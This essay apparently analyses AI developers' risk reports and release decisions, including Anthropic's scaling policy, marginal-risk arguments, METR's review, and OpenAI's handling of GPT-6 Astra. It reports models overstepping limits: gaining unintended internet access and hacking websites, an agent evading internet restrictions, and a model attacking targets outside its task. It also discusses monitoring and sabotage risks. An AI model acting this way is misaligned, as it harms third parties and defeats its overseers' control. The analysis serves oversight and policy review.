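In the summary of its February report, Anthropic went from the ratings to a verdict in two sentences. It believed the risks were low for each priority pathway. Given this, it believed its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do various beneficial things. The section on this judgement fills less than one page of a report of about 100 pages, while the section on sabotage fills 45.

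Several steps are missing. One is a definition of "low". Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" as a result. The choice of number matters a great deal when the harm could be the death of everyone. At the illustrative $10 million per death, the benefits would have to be worth at least this much:

| Yearly chance that everyone dies (invented) | Expected deaths per year | Benefits needed per year |
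|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $8 billion |

Many people would call all three of these chances low. A company might produce $8 billion of benefits a year, but $80 trillion is most of what the world produces in a year. So two people could agree that the risk is low but disagree about whether to proceed, and neither could use the rating to show that the other was wrong.

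The step of adding up the risks is also missing. If "low" meant anything under 1% a year, four low ratings could together mean a chance of nearly 4% a year that at least one catastrophe happens. The policy asks for an overall assessment as well as separate ones, but the meaning of "low" would be just as unclear in an overall rating.

The benefits are not quantified either. In February, Anthropic listed them as directing AI towards especially useful applications, making safer practices feasible for the industry and informing the world about AI. The August list, in Mowshowitz's account, includes delaying the general release of Mythos Preview, refusing to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and supporting safety laws. Many of these are attempts to reduce the danger from AI as a whole, so they could be measured on the same scale as the risks by estimating how much each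 has lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Without such estimates, nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks, or by how much.

A cost-benefit test also needs an alternative to compare the present course with. Anthropic could shut down, keep selling its existing models without training stronger ones, or train stronger ones a year later. Showing that the present course is better than shutting down wouldn't show that it is better than the other two options.

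### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic describes each risk in two ways. Absolute risk is the risk there would be if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to what other developers' systems already impose. Neither is the actual risk to the public, which is higher than the absolute risk if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

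The choice between the two measures can change how pathways rank. In an invented case, five developers have equally capable and equally well-protected models. AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of biological misuse, and an attacker needs help from only one of the models, no matter which. Loss of control also has a yearly chance of 0.1%, but each developer's systems separately contribute a fifth of it.

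| Pathway (all figures invented) | Absolute risk | Marginal risk of each developer | Sum of the five marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

If one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk of misuse, even though the five developers together add all of it. For loss of control, the developers' marginal risks do add up to the total risk. A developer that judged itself by marginal risk would therefore tend to neglect misuse, because that is where rivals' models can most easily replace its own.

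A test that weighs risks against benefits has to use the same scope for both. Absolute risk should be compared with the benefits of the whole industry, and marginal risk with the benefits that would be lost if one company left. Those lost benefits are much smaller if the company's customers could switch to a rival.

### The argument against pausing alone

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The current version drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In July it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

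The argument can be put in testable form using the earlier example of five developers that each add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk of loss of control. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. Pausing backfires only if it raises the risk from the other four by more than a quarter. That is a lot to assume, though it might happen if rivals hired the paused company's researchers or dropped the safety practices they had copied from it.

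A more careful developer has a better case for proceeding. If it contributes only 0.005 of the 0.1 points, pausing increases total risk once it raises the others' risk by more than about 5%. A reckless developer that contributes 0.06 points would have to believe that pausing would more than double the others' risk.

One objection is that every developer can reason this way. The arithmetic favours careful developers, but each can claim to be careful, and outsiders can't easily check. If all five accept the argument, the risk stays at 0.1%, even though a joint pause would remove that risk for as long as the pause lasted. The research centre GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*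 (2026), objects that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions.

A leading developer affects the risk from its rivals when it proceeds as well as when it stops. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic accepts in its August report that rivals train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own development and learn from its research. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the field. If these effects speed up careless developers, Anthropic causes part of the danger it attributes to them.

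Rivals sometimes slow down. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, its next leading model. An analyst told Axios that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first.

Anthropic's policy deals with such cases through conditional commitments. The ones that require delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research:

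| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
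| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The policy adds that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases. The commitments to delay come closest to answering the objection that everyone can use the same argument, because companies that all adopted them could hold each other back. But the commitments depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and private safety work, which competitors have reasons to hide. When the evidence is unclear, neither commitment applies.

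### Who has to approve

If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and show how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of keeping its existing models or building stronger ones, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

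An extra check makes sense here, since the marginal argument is the easiest one to abuse. But Anthropic itself decides whether absolute risk is high. As long as it rates every pathway low, it doesn't need the marginal argument and the extra approvals don't apply, so the people who draft and approve a rating also influence who has to sign.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at any other time. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should do so next time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They normally have 30 days to comment, so the company can approve a report before they finish.

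### What outside critics found

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the February section on automated research and had access to some material that Anthropic did not publish. It concluded that the section didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the questions were perfectly worded and nobody in a random sample of 16 thought the model could do researchers' jobs, as many as 17% of a large staff could still think so.

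METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had looked for full automation of research, but AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. The signs of faster research that Anthropic reported in August make this gap look more serious.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field. With only the February report, it would probably have disagreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated for changes that Anthropic was expected to make, keeps the finding that the support was inadequate.

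A poorly supported rating is a problem for a decision procedure even when the rating is correct. Anthropic had to decide before the later evidence existed, and if it assesses the next model the same way, it may be wrong.

Mowshowitz covers the whole August report and disagrees with more of it. He would be inclined to rate the risk from misalignment as medium. The arguments for low risk were weaker than he had expected, so reading them made him slightly less confident. His worry about relying on example threats extends to Anthropic's list of eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, since showing that each is unlikely does little to rule out a route nobody thought of.

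His most concrete objection is to the claim that Anthropic would notice a badly misaligned model. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A period without alarms divides the odds that a dangerous model exists by ten if monitoring would catch such a model nine times in ten, but only halves them if monitoring would catch it half the time.

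Mowshowitz also doubts that thresholds constrain developers. He expects that Anthropic or any other leading developer would change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would be cautious about an obviously dangerous model even if it stayed below the threshold. If he is right, public safety depends more on the good judgement of a few executives than on the written rules.

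He thinks it has been good so far, and that Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. This matters when comparing companies, because one that publishes nothing gives critics nothing to quote. On the final cost-benefit verdict, he says only that Anthropic "cannot be objective about this".

### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made different decisions about two closely related models. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), from Axios, reports that OpenAI kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. By the end of the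 month, OpenAI had shelved the October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), from Reuters, says that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI will accept a severe risk of misuse but not a risk of loss of control. The decisions fit that view, but they also fit a company that gives both risks equal weight and has a better safeguard for one of them:

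| Model (all figures invented) | Danger | Yearly risk before safeguards | Share that safeguards remove | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyber misuse | 10% | 98% | 0.2% |
| B | Acting outside its authority | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

With a limit of 0.5% for each danger, the company releases A and shelves B, although A was ten times as dangerous before safeguards. It would still shelve B if it considered B's danger only two thirds as bad as cyber misuse. So we can't tell from these decisions which danger OpenAI considers worse, or by how much.

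They do suggest that a Critical rating describes what a model can do and isn't by itself a reason to stop. A developer can refuse cyber requests from the public and give the full functions only to people it has vetted. It can't confine the danger this way when the model itself ignores limits, because even a trusted customer could trigger the problem.

Other differences weaken the comparison further. OpenAI had more reason for caution by late September. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, and the company then paused much of the work on its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Shelving an update may also have cost less than shelving the flagship.

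The released model also had the fault that stopped its successor. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulations in which a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute reported this on 28 September, after the release. The public record doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 was stopped because it behaved worse or because OpenAI had become stricter.

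Some dangers also remain when a developer decides not to release a model. Criminals can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach, unless they steal it, but a misaligned model can sabotage its developer's research without being released. Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2 but uses it in its own work. This restriction reduces the risk of misuse far more than the risk of sabotage. A company that wants to reduce both has to decide separately about internal use, as Anthropic did when it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls.

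### Checks for a reviewer

Someone reviewing such a decision, whether a board member, a regulator or an outside expert, can test it without access to the model:

1. Ask several of the assessors, separately, what yearly probability and what size of harm they mean by each rating. If their answers for "low" differ by a factor of 100, the word can't support a cost-benefit verdict.
2. Set aside everything learned after the decision and ask whether the remaining evidence supports the rating. Anthropic's February rating for automated research failed this test in METR's review.
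3. For every rating that changed, find out whether the danger, the evidence, the confidence or the definition changed. For every rating that stayed the same, ask whether a new definition is hiding a rise.
4. Find the claims that several ratings share, such as the claim that models can't hide misbehaviour, and work out the total again with each of them false.
5. Ask for the total in both senses, the chance of any catastrophe and the summed expected harm, and check that the benefits cover the same companies and the same period as the risks.
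6. Put the name of the least careful competitor into any argument from marginal risk. If the argument would let that company proceed as well, ask for evidence that applies only to the developer making it.
7. Check that someone approved the model's internal use as well as its release, and that they considered sabotage as well as misuse.
8. Ask what result would have led the developer to stop, and whether anyone wrote it down before the tests. If nobody can name one, the ratings probably didn't affect the decision.
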